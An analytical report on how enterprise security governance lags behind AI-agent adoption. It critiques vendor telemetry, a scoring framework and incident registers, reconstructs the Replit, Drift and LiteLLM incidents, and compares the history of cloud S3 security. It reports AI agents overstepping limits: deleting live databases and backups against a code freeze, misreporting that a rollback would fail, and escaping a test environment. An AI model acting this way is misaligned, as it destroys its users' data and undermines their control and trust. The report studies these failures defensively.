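Security software on staff laptops can detect some of the agents on them. Microsoft's Defender recognises more than 20 agents on Windows and macOS, including Claude Code and Cursor, which write and run code. It can't recognise agents that employees wrote themselves, and it searches only devices that the company has enrolled. CrowdStrike (2026), which also protects devices, announced that its software had detected more than 1,800 different AI applications and nearly 160 million instances of them. These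 figures cover AI applications of every kind and don't count agents separately. CrowdStrike doesn't explain its method beyond referring to its quarterly results.

Permission logs show which outside applications can reach a company's data. When an employee clicks "allow" to let an application read their email, the email provider records who gave the permission and what it covers. The log misses agents that sign in with an employee's saved password, and it may not show whether an application acts on its own. It can also list agents that nobody uses any more, because a permission can long outlast the task it was for, as Grip Security's *The Hidden Layer of AI Risk* explains. Grip, which sells software for monitoring online services, counts about one AI agent for every 17 identities. SecurityWeek's *Shadow AI Risk* reports a broader Grip figure, an average of 140 AI-enabled services per organisation,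 but it is less useful here because Grip's definition of AI includes browser extensions and AI features inside ordinary office software.

Netskope, which inspects companies' internet traffic, identifies agents partly by the label that a program attaches to its web requests. Programs built with LangChain, a popular library for building agents, have a label that begins with the library's name. Netskope also checks where requests are sent, because people who open ChatGPT in a browser connect to a different address from programs that use OpenAI's models. Between February and May 2025, 66% of the organisations it observed had traffic to the address for programs, but 5.5% were running agents on their own machines that sent a recognisable label. The rest of the traffic could have come from agents or from ordinary software, so the 5.5% is a minimum.

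The shop's agent could appear in all four kinds of record, so adding the totals could count it four times. Microsoft's Defender can combine cloud agents and device agents in one inventory for a single customer, but the published industry totals do not match records this way.

### Orca Security's scan of cloud accounts

The *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) from Orca Security, which sells cloud scanning software, covers the production systems of more than 1,200 customers in the second quarter of 2026. Of these customers, 51.5% had adopted AI to build their own applications, and 56.2% of the adopters had deployed an agent framework, a library of ready-made code for building agents. If both figures use the same definition of an adopter, about 29% of all the customers had deployed a framework.

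Orca counts a framework on a production system as an agent deployment. A scanner can detect the framework, but a programmer may have installed it for an experiment and never removed it.

The 56.2% is also hard to reconcile with Orca's figures for individual frameworks. LangGraph was the most common, at 25% of AI adopters, followed by AutoGen at 3%. No other framework can have exceeded 3%, so reaching 56.2% would take about nine more, with no overlap in the companies using them. The 25% may be a share of all customers, as another passage in the report suggests, which would put LangGraph at about half of adopters. Or the 56.2% may include general LangChain libraries, which 60% of adopters had and which programmers also use for ordinary chatbots. In that case, it overstates the use of agents.

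Orca's count of agents on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running AI models and agents, is more direct because Bedrock manages each agent as a separate item. Orca found 786 agents at 8% of organisations and reports an average of roughly 15 for each organisation using Bedrock. Dividing 786 by 15 gives about 52 organisations, which is 8% of the 620 or so AI adopters but about 4% of all 1,200 customers. Netskope's figure a year earlier was higher, with 14% of organisations building or using Bedrock agents, probably because its traffic records include experiments and Orca's scan covers only production systems.

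| Weakness | Share of | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Bedrock guardrails configured | Organisations using Bedrock | – | 57.1% |
| At least one AI key stored insecurely | AI adopters | – | 29.5% |
| At least one OpenAI key stored insecurely | OpenAI users | 20% | 28.4% |
| At least one Anthropic key stored insecurely | Users of Anthropic's programming tools | 13% | 40% |
| At least one AI software package with a known vulnerability | Organisations with AI packages | 62% | 81% |
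| Login by key still enabled | Organisations using OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | – | 94% |

Only the guardrails figure is about agents. Bedrock's guardrails are optional filters that block chosen topics and harmful content and check answers against source documents. If the 57.1% describes the 50 or so organisations with Bedrock agents, it represents fewer than 30 companies, and the margin of error would be about 14 points even for a random sample. Some of those companies may filter their agents' inputs and outputs with another supplier's product, which this measure would not count.

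*2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026), Orca's own summary, states that most adopters with agent frameworks lack "formal safety controls". This extends a finding about Bedrock users, perhaps 50 companies, to roughly 350, most of which do not use Bedrock agents.

Another prominent figure, that 99.9% of AI vulnerability alerts with an available fix remain unpatched, has a misleading denominator. Orca calculated it from 104,390 alerts that "could be closed today", which seems to leave out vulnerabilities that customers had already fixed and would therefore inflate the unpatched share.

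Woo also writes that the gap between adoption and security widened on nearly every measure between 2024 and 2026, but in Orca's own comparison of the two years, six of the ten security measures got worse and four improved. Among the improvements, the share of users of SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, who left full administrator access switched on fell from 98% to 75.8%. Orca did not track agent frameworks in 2024, so its data cannot yet show a trend for agents.

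### Adoption figures from Microsoft and Netskope

Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* defines what it counts more clearly. It reports that over 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had active agents built with Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, two Microsoft tools that require little or no programming. It counts an agent as active if the agent was in production and had at least one exchange with a user, or one run on its own, during the last 28 days of November 2025.

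A company therefore counts even if one employee asked one agent a single question. Suppose each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using such an agent in a given month. The chance that at least one person does so is:

50,000 employees: 1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 99%

250 employees: 1 − 0.9999^250 ≈ 2.5%

Employees behave the same way in both companies, yet nearly all companies of the larger size would count as adopters and hardly any of the smaller size would. The 80% figure does not measure how heavily Fortune 500 companies rely on agents. It could also understate the share that have any agents, because it excludes agents built with other suppliers' tools.

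Microsoft presents this figure alongside a survey finding that only 47% of organisations have security controls specifically for generative AI. The survey covered 1,725 data security leaders in several countries, not the Fortune 500, so the difference of more than 33 points between the two figures is not a reliable measure of the level gap.

Telemetry is most useful for dating adoption. Netskope's newest figures, to July 2026, show Claude Code in use at 75% of organisations and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at 58%. Both were below 1% a year earlier. Few surveys could date the start of adoption so precisely, although here too an organisation may be counted as an adopter with only one user.

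Netskope's closest measure of governance is the share of AI users with personal accounts, which their employers do not manage. It fell from 60% in May 2025 to 44% in the latest figures, though it stopped falling around March 2026 and has since risen slightly. These figures include people who only use chatbots, so they cannot be compared with the spread of coding agents to calculate a lag. They do suggest that companies stopped gaining control of AI accounts while coding agents were still spreading.

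### Vendors' customers and missing approvals

All these companies observe only their own customers, and Netskope uses only a subset of those. Firms that buy cloud security software probably have more cloud systems than average, and so more agents, but also better security. The security companies' figures would then overstate both adoption and control among firms in general, so the level gap could be too large or too small.

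A scan also can't show whether anyone approved an agent. A security team might review an agent that reads only public product manuals and decide it needs no guardrails. The scanner would flag that agent, but not one that an engineer launched with the filters on without telling anyone.

To measure approval, a company would have to compare the agents its scanner finds with its list of approved agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend making this comparison regularly. If a scanner found 200 agents and 40 of them were on the list, the approved share would be at most 20%, because the scanner would have missed some agents. None of these vendors publishes such a figure, which would require access to customers' approval records as well as their systems.

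### Scoring public documents

Researchers without access to companies' systems can grade what companies publish. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) scores 35 agent deployments using case studies, engineering blogs, conference talks and job advertisements. It grades four layers of governance from 0 to 1: control of each agent, control of interactions between agents, human oversight, and operations such as releasing and withdrawing agents. A layer scores 0.25 if the documents show at least a quarter of the controls listed for it running on at least some live agents.

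The overall score gives the weakest layer the most weight:

score = 0.6 × lowest layer + 0.4 × average of the four layers

A deployment needs a score of 0.25 to leave the lowest of five levels, and all 35 scored between 0 and 0.125. Twenty-eight had identical scores, with 0.25 on three layers and zero on interactions between agents, which gives an overall score of 0.4 × 0.1875 = 0.075.

The zero for interactions largely determines the overall score. A company that scored 0.75 on each of the other layers, which requires every listed control across all its agents and yearly drills, would still score only 0.4 × 0.5625 = 0.225 overall. The zero would also put a company with a single agent at the lowest level, although it has no interactions between agents to control.

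The scoring rule treats a control as absent if no public document mentions it, so low scores could partly reflect missing disclosure. If companies fail to disclose good practice, this rule would favour the study's hypothesis that most deployments would score low, although the paper suggests it could do the opposite. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences in public, and a case study written to attract customers is unlikely to list them. The 28 identical scores may therefore reflect similar disclosures rather than similar security practices.

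Telukunta and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the scores as lower bounds and acknowledge that documents show disclosed rather than deployed capability. But they argue that the zero for interactions is "unlikely to be a disclosure artifact", because the tools to control interactions do not yet exist. In their review of 22 products for running agents, none fully covered the interaction layer and only three covered part of it.

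This answer is only partly convincing. They graded the products from public documentation too, and a company can build controls that nobody sells. They also write that they have run the mechanisms behind every principle in the framework at the scale of a Fortune 50 company. If so, at least one large organisation has had controls on interactions, and the public record of the 35 deployments would not reveal others like it.

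Because none of the 35 showed such a control, the paper also calculates with 95% confidence that fewer than 8.6% of similar deployments have one (3 ÷ 35). That limit assumes every company with the control mentions it publicly. If only one in five did, the limit would rise to 43% (8.6 ÷ 0.2).

The paper includes its full assessment form for companies to use on themselves. Scoring even a few of the same 35 deployments from internal documents would show how much the public documents leave out.

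## Three security incidents and how they were recorded

Telemetry can show that an agent is running but rarely what harm it has done. The best evidence of harm comes from accounts that companies and investigators publish after an incident, and three incidents have unusually detailed accounts. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database. In August 2025 attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, a chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, to copy data from many of its customers. In March 2026 attackers published tampered releases of LiteLLM, a free tool that connects software to AI models.

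Replit's agent made a mistake, thieves took Drift's credentials, and LiteLLM's users trusted a supplier that attackers had broken into. A security review before launch would probably have exposed the weakness at Replit's customer, but it could easily have approved Drift and LiteLLM.

### The Replit agent's mistake

Replit runs an online service in which a customer describes an app and an agent writes the code, runs it and manages its database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community and events business for software entrepreneurs, used the service to build an app around a database of executive contacts. The Spanish university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a press article about Replit's chief executive, which reports that Lemkin kept both the app and its database on Replit and had worked with the agent for nine days.

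Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SFist (2025), he had also instructed the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted the live database anyway, and Lemkin posted about it on X on 18 July 2025.

Much of the coverage quoted the agent's output that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model generates such an explanation in the same way as any other answer. The agent's message to Lemkin that a rollback (restoring an earlier saved state) would not work was wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that he then recovered the data manually, while the article about the chief executive credits Replit with the recovery. In both accounts the data was recovered, so the lasting harm was lost time and trust.

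Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the agent had been working in development, the area for unfinished changes, but had deleted data from production, the live version. It could do this because its login could write to the production database. The code freeze was only text in the model's input and did not restrict that access. With a login that could not write to production, the same mistake would have damaged only test data. After the incident, Replit separated the two databases automatically, improved its rollback system and began building a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything.

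Replit's changes protected only Replit's customers. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a similar failure nine months later. A coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The agent's login could also reach the backups, so it deleted those too, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

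### The theft of Drift's tokens

Companies put Drift on their websites to chat with visitors and pass sales leads to staff. To save those leads, Drift needs access to the company's customer database, which is often hosted by Salesforce. An administrator grants this access once, and Salesforce issues an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one online service act inside another without a password. Salesloft held these tokens for its customers.

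According to the law firm alert McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, an advisory from Google's threat intelligence group, reconstructed what followed:

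- From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce accounts and export large volumes of records. They then searched the records for passwords and for keys to other systems, such as Amazon's cloud.
- On 9 August they also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts that customers had connected to Drift.
- On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store.
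- On 26 August Google published its advisory, and two days later it warned customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Later accounts often leave out "potentially". HALOCK's *What Happened in the Salesloft Data Breach?* gives the number affected as over 700, and names Cloudflare, Nutanix, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler among them. The harm to each organisation depended on what it kept in Salesforce. According to NHI Mgmt Group, the records stolen from Palo Alto Networks included support notes in which some customers had shared login details.

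Drift is an AI agent, but its language model played no part in the theft. The attackers had the tokens, so they could go straight to Salesforce without tricking the model with a hidden instruction. An ordinary contact form with the same tokens would have exposed its users in the same way. The case therefore shows the danger of the access companies give to agents, but it is not evidence that agents behave unpredictably.

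### The tampered releases of LiteLLM

LiteLLM saves programmers from writing separate code for each AI company's models. Many agent frameworks include it, so a company can run LiteLLM without anyone there having chosen it. Programmers usually install it from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages.

The attackers reached LiteLLM through another supplier's product, Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their code. Attackers had already tampered with Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, identify three weaknesses in their own process. They had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so their system ran the tampered copy. Every step of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps. And those secrets included permanent credentials for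 publishing new releases.

The attackers used the stolen credentials to publish a malicious version, 1.82.7, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, and then a second, 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

Users found the tampering partly by luck, because a bug in the malicious code started an endless chain of processes that crashed computers, according to Trend Micro. Callum McMahon of the research company FutureSearch traced the cause. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recorded that the owner's account then closed the public warning as "not planned", while hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very probably taken over the account.

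Accounts of the attack differ on how long the bad versions were online. LiteLLM reported about 40 minutes. NHS Digital, in an alert to the British health service, gave 10:39 to 13:38, or about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes. It puts the first user report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, at about 11:58 if PyPI started counting at 10:39. On LiteLLM's figure, the packages would have gone offline at about 11:19, well before anyone had reported them, so PyPI's longer figure is more credible than LiteLLM's.

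Estimates of downloads changed as well. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gave more than 40,000, and PyPI later counted more than 119,000. PyPI also used its count to estimate how many installations had no fixed version and took whatever was newest:

normal rate: 15 to 20 million installs a week ≈ 1,500 to 2,000 a minute

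expected in 152 minutes: about 226,000 to 302,000

119,000 ÷ 302,000 ≈ 39%, and 119,000 ÷ 226,000 ≈ 53%

PyPI rounds this to between 40% and 50% of installs, not of companies. An automated system that rebuilds an app every few minutes can download LiteLLM hundreds of times a day, so 119,000 downloads could represent a few thousand companies or far more.

The best-known victim is Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Mercor confirmed that the attack exposed sensitive personal data in a notice reported in Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Lawyers filed a proposed class action on 21 April. Hausfeld, one of the two law firms involved, says in *Mercor Data Breach* that the stolen data reportedly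 amounts to several terabytes, but the firm has an interest in a high figure.

### What a security review could have prevented

All three products had approval of some kind. Lemkin ran his company and chose Replit himself. Drift's customers had bought it and connected it to their own systems, and Salesforce offered it in its official store. Some companies had deliberately installed LiteLLM, and others had approved a larger product that contained it. No account lists secret use of a tool by staff as a cause. It is harder to tell whether a proper security review, or any other part of governance, would have changed the outcome.

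| Part of governance | Replit | Drift | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Little effect, since Lemkin knew about the agent | Faster response, by listing what Drift could reach | Faster response, if it listed components inside other products |
| Named owner | Little effect, since Lemkin was the owner | Faster response | Faster response |
| Review before launch | Probably prevented it | Unlikely to find the weakness | Unlikely to find the weakness |
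| Limited credentials | Prevented it | Reduced the loss | Reduced the loss, with fewer keys to steal |
| Monitoring | Too slow to stop a deletion | Could have cut the theft short | Too slow to stop the theft, but useful afterwards |
| Incident plan | Faster recovery | Faster replacement of stolen passwords | Faster replacement of stolen keys |

A reviewer at SaaStr could have found the problem by asking whether the agent's login could change the live database. Replit did not yet separate the databases automatically, so the reviewer might have recommended keeping the live data elsewhere, or at least keeping a copy that the agent couldn't touch. A founder trying out a new tool for nine days is unlikely to have commissioned a review. The lack of one matters here, but a review would have led to a limit on the agent's access, which Lemkin could have set himself.

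Several victims of the Drift incident were security companies, which presumably examine their suppliers more carefully than most. This is the best evidence that reviewed deployments were vulnerable too. A reviewer would have seen an established product from an established supplier, and a questionnaire would not have helped because Salesloft did not know about the intruders.

A review could still have reduced the damage if it had led to limits on the token. Trend Micro recommends IP allow-listing, in which a service accepts a token only from approved internet addresses. Google listed 20 addresses that the attackers used. Eighteen were exit points of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, and the other two were at cloud providers. A Salesforce customer that accepted Drift's token only from Salesloft's servers would very probably have blocked all 20.

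Shorter-lived tokens might also have helped. If the attackers stole the tokens by the end of June, the tokens still worked at least 39 days later. Replacing them every 30 days would have made the stolen copies useless before the data theft began, unless the attackers still had enough access to take the new ones. Customers who watched their logs could also have noticed that one of the attackers' programs, which identified itself to Salesforce as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", was new. The attackers deleted their query jobs but did not affect the logs.

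The LiteLLM incident shows how an approval can go out of date without anyone noticing. A company that inspected the tool in February 2026 would have found nothing wrong, since LiteLLM later checked every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and found them clean. But if the company installed new versions automatically, it would then have replaced the reviewed code with unreviewed code, while its records still listed LiteLLM as approved.

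The effective controls were on package updates. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records each package's exact version and a fingerprint of its contents so that the installer rejects anything different. It also recommends a cooldown, a setting that refuses packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the bad LiteLLM versions, which were available for 2 hours 32 minutes, and the bad versions of telnyx, another package tampered with in the same campaign, which were available for 3 hours 42 minutes.

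A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes. PyPI advises companies to combine it with a scanner that finds known weaknesses, and some update tools let security fixes skip the wait. The attackers got into LiteLLM through a security scanner it ran, so security tools also need pinned versions and limited access.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the whole program, avoided the attack without taking any action because LiteLLM had pinned every component in it to a specific version. Two companies with identical approval procedures could therefore have had opposite outcomes, depending on how an engineer had installed LiteLLM. The main vendor polls cover approvals, identities and monitoring, and a company could score well on all three while installing software without pinned versions.

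DSIT found that 15% of British businesses review the cyber risks of their immediate suppliers and 6% review those of their wider supply chain. Among large businesses, 48% review immediate suppliers. But for a company whose agent framework contained LiteLLM, the first tampered product, Trivy, was three steps up the supply chain. Reviewing suppliers one by one is unlikely to reach that far, so limiting what any component can read on a company's machines offers better protection.

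### The entries in public registers

Two public registers are meant to record events like these. Human editors at the AI Incident Database group press reports of the same event under one number. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects and classifies news reports automatically. Its entries carry AI-generated summaries and a warning that they do not represent the OECD's official views.

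Both registers include the Replit case. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* dates it to 18 July 2025 and attaches five press reports. Four of the headlines describe a deleted database, and the fifth describes a deleted "codebase", which is the program rather than its data. The entry lists Replit as both the developer and the deployer of the agent, and SaaStr and Lemkin among those harmed. That is reasonable for studying AI products, but it obscures the role of SaaStr, whose governance matters here because it put the agent to work on its own data. The entry has no field for who approved the agent or what it could access.

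An automated system classified the case as "Lack of capability or robustness", under AI system failures, rather than under privacy and security. Someone who searched only the security category would miss it, even though excessive access allowed the damage.

OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) labels the case an AI Incident, partly because of "permanent data loss", but the data was recovered. The summary may rely on coverage from before the recovery was widely known, but nobody has corrected it. Anyone using the OECD's entries to count permanent data losses would include one that did not happen.

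An OECD entry for the Drift theft is hard to find, if one exists. The case fits an AI register badly because the theft involved no fault in the AI model. The security vendor PointGuard AI does include it in its own list of AI incidents. The summary in *AI Supply Chain Failure Breaches Salesforce Accounts of 700 Enterprises* begins "When AI Turns Rogue", although the body correctly describes stolen tokens. A count of rogue agents based on such headings would wrongly include a theft that did not involve the agent.

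The OECD's monitor includes the LiteLLM attack, but its entry, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), concentrates on one victim, Mercor. It gives the business function as "Human resource management", presumably because Mercor is a recruitment company, so a search by business function for attacks on software infrastructure would miss it. The explanation for the label also discusses an unrelated leak of source code from Anthropic as one of "both incidents", so the system seems to have merged two news stories. The summary gives only a number for the thousands of other affected companies.

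OSV, a software vulnerability database that developers use to check their packages, identifies the two malicious versions of LiteLLM, so a company can find out whether it installed them. But OSV does not record who was harmed, and someone searching a list of AI incidents would have no reason to look there. To reconstruct the case, a researcher has to combine OSV's data with company notices and press reports.

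Breach notices are a third source, and they too record only part of each event. Notification laws mostly concern personal data, and many American state laws apply only when someone has gained access to it, so they often wouldn't cover a deletion like Replit's. Mercor's notice names LiteLLM, but a company that lost only cloud keys may have had no duty to publish anything, even if attackers could use those keys later.

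### Entries without an incident and agents as intruders

Some entries in the OECD monitor do not describe specific events. In April 2026 it added *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents*, based on a vendor's report that 32% of organisations had experienced API-related breaches. The monitor classes the entry as an AI Hazard, meaning that harm could plausibly follow. According to its explanation, there was no specific AI incident and AI's involvement was indirect, which conflicts with the title's claim that agents drive the surge.

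This classification follows the OECD's rules, but it can mislead anyone who counts entries without separating hazards from incidents. It can also lead writers to count the same evidence twice. For example, a vendor publishes a survey, the monitor records the news coverage as an entry, and a later writer cites the growing number of entries as support for the survey.

*Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, as evidence that governance trails adoption. But the totals cover AI of every kind, and would also rise if journalists became more interested in AI failures. They do not show how many incidents involved a company's own agents, or whether better governance would have prevented any of them.

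Several incidents from the second half of 2026 are called "agent" incidents for other reasons, and their public records are less detailed than those of the earlier three. In two of them, the agent was the intruder. Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, describes a case in which an agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* describes how a security researcher's agent escaped its test environment and gained access to an internal tool at WorkOS, a company that sells login software. Neither victim's security team could have prevented the event by reviewing its own agents.

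Even when the agent is the victim's own, people may disagree about whether to blame it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* covers an October 2026 case involving the Swedish version of the competition show *The Challenge*. Newspaper sources said that an agent with access to the production server had deleted the finished season. TV4, the broadcaster, investigated and blamed "the human factor". Both could be right, since a person may have given the agent access it should not have had, and a failed backup made the deletion much worse, but a register editor would still have to choose a label.

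A narrower definition gives a cleaner count but leaves out much of the risk. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. That definition includes the Replit deletion but excludes the Drift and LiteLLM attacks, which affected far more companies.

### Incidents that never become public

Most security incidents are never recorded in a register. DSIT found that only 40% of the British businesses that identified a breach or attack in the past year had reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the organisation. About 612,000 businesses had identified one, so roughly 367,000 did not report their most disruptive one externally. Even an external report need not be public, since a business may tell only its bank or the police.

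Many of these breaches were minor. About half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing, and the median perceived cost of the worst breach was £0. A small firm has little reason to report an email that nobody opened, so the share of serious breaches that become known could be higher than 40%. The figure is also not specific to agents, because DSIT does not separate incidents that involve AI.

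The survey also covers only breaches that businesses noticed and were willing to mention to an interviewer. Of the businesses that reported a breach, 62% kept an internal record. At many of the others, a researcher with full access to the company's files would find no record of the breach.

These losses multiply. Suppose companies notice half of all agent incidents and report 40% of those to someone outside, and journalists cover one in twenty of the reported ones. A register based on news would then contain 1% of all incidents (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05). If journalists doubled their coverage the following year, the register would show twice as many incidents even if the real number had not changed. Registers can therefore provide detailed cases to study, but not the incident rate needed to compare well-governed and poorly governed companies.

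## Cloud computing: how long security controls took

AI agents are too new to show how a lag between adoption and security ends. Cloud computing, in which companies rent storage and processing power over the internet, has a record of about twenty years, during which officials wrote guidance, companies leaked a great deal of data, and a fix came mostly from the supplier.

### From launch to automatic protection

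The best-documented example is S3, the storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), where customers keep files in containers called buckets. AWS launched S3 in 2006 (*S3 Provides Application Programming Interface for Highly Scalable Reliable, Low-Latency Storage*, 2006). The security company Rapid7 (2018) dates the first reports of exposed buckets to 2013. AWS introduced an optional block on public access in 2018 (AWS, 2018) and later made it automatic (AWS, *Heads-Up*).

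| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2006 | AWS launches S3 |
| April and November 2009 | The Cloud Security Alliance, then the European Union's cyber security agency, publish guidance on cloud risks |
| December 2011 | The US standards agency NIST publishes guidelines for public clouds, and the US government sets up FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for federal agencies |
| 2013 | Rapid7 writes about publicly exposed buckets |
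| 2015 | An international standard for cloud security, ISO/IEC 27017, appears |
| November 2017 | AWS adds warning labels to public buckets |
| 15 November 2018 | AWS offers an optional block on public access |
| 27 April 2023 | The block is automatic for new buckets everywhere |

The optional block came 12 years and 8 months after S3's launch, and the automatic one came 4 years and 5 months later. Counting from 2006 probably exaggerates the delay, since few companies kept sensitive data in S3 in its first years. Outsiders had publicly described the problem by 2013, and counting from then, the optional block took about five years and the automatic one about ten.

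These intervals show how long the supplier took. Measuring the lag among firms would require knowing how many customers had switched the block on in each year.

Guidance and certification existed several years before the best-known leaks. FedRAMP and similar schemes mainly examine the provider, but the leaks came from settings customers had chosen.

### How private storage became public

Under what AWS calls shared responsibility, AWS looks after the buildings, machines and software that run S3, while the customer decides who may read each file. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*, new buckets have always been private, but customers could open them to other AWS accounts or to anyone on the internet.

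Suppose the furniture shop keeps product photos and a backup of its customer list in one bucket. A web designer needs the photos, so an employee makes the whole bucket public. The website works, the staff open their files as before, and they get no warning that strangers can download the customer list.

Large companies made such mistakes too. Fortune (2018) reported that Accenture, which advises other firms on technology, had left more than 137 gigabytes of data open, including 40,000 unencrypted passwords. In August 2018 a researcher found that Spyfone, which sells software for monitoring children's phones, had exposed several terabytes of photos. Outside researchers found both leaks, which suggests that neither company was checking its own buckets well.

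Even careful staff will expose something if they create enough buckets. Suppose an employee wrongly opens one bucket in every 1,000. For a company with 2,000 buckets, the chance of at least one exposure is:

1 − 0.999^2,000 ≈ 86%

AWS first tried to make the mistake easier to see by putting an orange label on public buckets and adding tools for checking permissions in November 2017. A year later, TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security* concluded that none of this seemed to have worked. A label helps only if somebody sees it and knows the bucket should be private.

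### Safer defaults

The 2018 block overrode permissions instead of reporting them. AWSInsider (2018) presented it as a response to a "rash of data leaks" and described four settings that an administrator could switch on for one bucket or a whole account. Once these were on, employees could not open a bucket to the public, so the company relied on one administrator's decision rather than on every employee setting permissions correctly every time.

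But someone still had to decide to enable the block. In a later blog post, AWS strongly encouraged customers who were not using it to spend five minutes switching it on. Customers who had never heard of exposed buckets were the least likely to read the post.

In 2023, AWS began blocking public access by default on new buckets created by programs, as it already did for those created through its website, so customers no longer had to turn the block on themselves. A customer who wants a public bucket has to delete the block and then grant public access. Deleting the block requires a separate permission, which a company can limit to a few people.

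A default of this kind raises the protected share of new buckets to nearly 100% within weeks, whatever each customer's security team does. Older buckets keep their settings, so the 2023 change did not protect a bucket that a company opened in 2016 and forgot. AWS's announcement does not include a count of public buckets before or after the change, and the argument that it succeeded is based mainly on how the block works.

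### The Capital One breach

The block on public access would not have stopped the most expensive cloud failure of the period. In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, took the data of more than 100 million people from the American bank Capital One.

Thompson had built a tool to scan AWS accounts for configuration mistakes, and used the mistakes it found to take data from more than 30 organisations, according to *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington. The FBI's criminal complaint says a misconfigured firewall at Capital One let Thompson send commands to one of the bank's servers and obtain the login of a role with permission to read the bank's private storage buckets. A firewall has little need to read customer records, so a narrower role would have greatly reduced the loss.

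The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), traced the failure to decisions made years earlier and fined Capital One $80 million on 6 August 2020. In its announcement, OCC (2020) gave two reasons: the bank had not set up effective risk assessment before moving significant operations to the cloud, and had not corrected the deficiencies in time. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) dates the risk assessment failure to "in or around 2015". Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings.

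The order required Capital One to submit a plan for better risk assessment within 90 days. After submitting it, the bank had to send the OCC a full assessment before making any major technology change. At this one bank, about five years passed between the move to the cloud and a binding requirement for review before launch.

Capital One had an internal audit team and an audit committee, but the OCC found that the auditors missed numerous weaknesses and that the board did not act effectively on some of the concerns they raised. The OCC made these findings after the theft, when the weaknesses were easier to see, and it did not claim that a proper assessment in 2015 would have found the faulty firewall.

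The breach cost Capital One another $190 million in customer settlements. American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach* reports that the bank still continued its cloud migration and that the OCC later ended the order.

### Written policies ten years on

British surveys allow a rough test of whether ordinary firms caught up. DSIT's 2025/2026 breaches survey found that 74% of businesses backed up data through a cloud service, 36% had a formal cyber security policy, and 71% of those policies covered cloud computing. The Department for Culture, Media & Sport (2016) asked 1,008 businesses similar questions in the first survey of the series, between November 2015 and February 2016.

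| Share of all businesses, unless stated | 2015–16 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use cloud services | 49% | 74% (backup only) |
| Have a formal cyber security policy | 29% | 36% |
| Policies that cover cloud computing, as a share of policies | 52% | 71% |
| Have a policy that covers cloud computing | 15% | 26% |
| Level gap | 34 points | 48 points |

The share of businesses with a policy that covers cloud computing is the product of the two rows above it:

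29% × 52% = 15%

36% × 71% = 26%

About half of the rise came from an increase in the number of policies, and about half from wider coverage within them. Cloud use grew faster, so the gap between the two levels widened.

Cloud use had reached 49% by February 2016, but policies covering it were at only 26% in autumn 2025. The time lag at the 49% level is therefore more than nine and a half years, and it will keep growing until policies also reach 49%.

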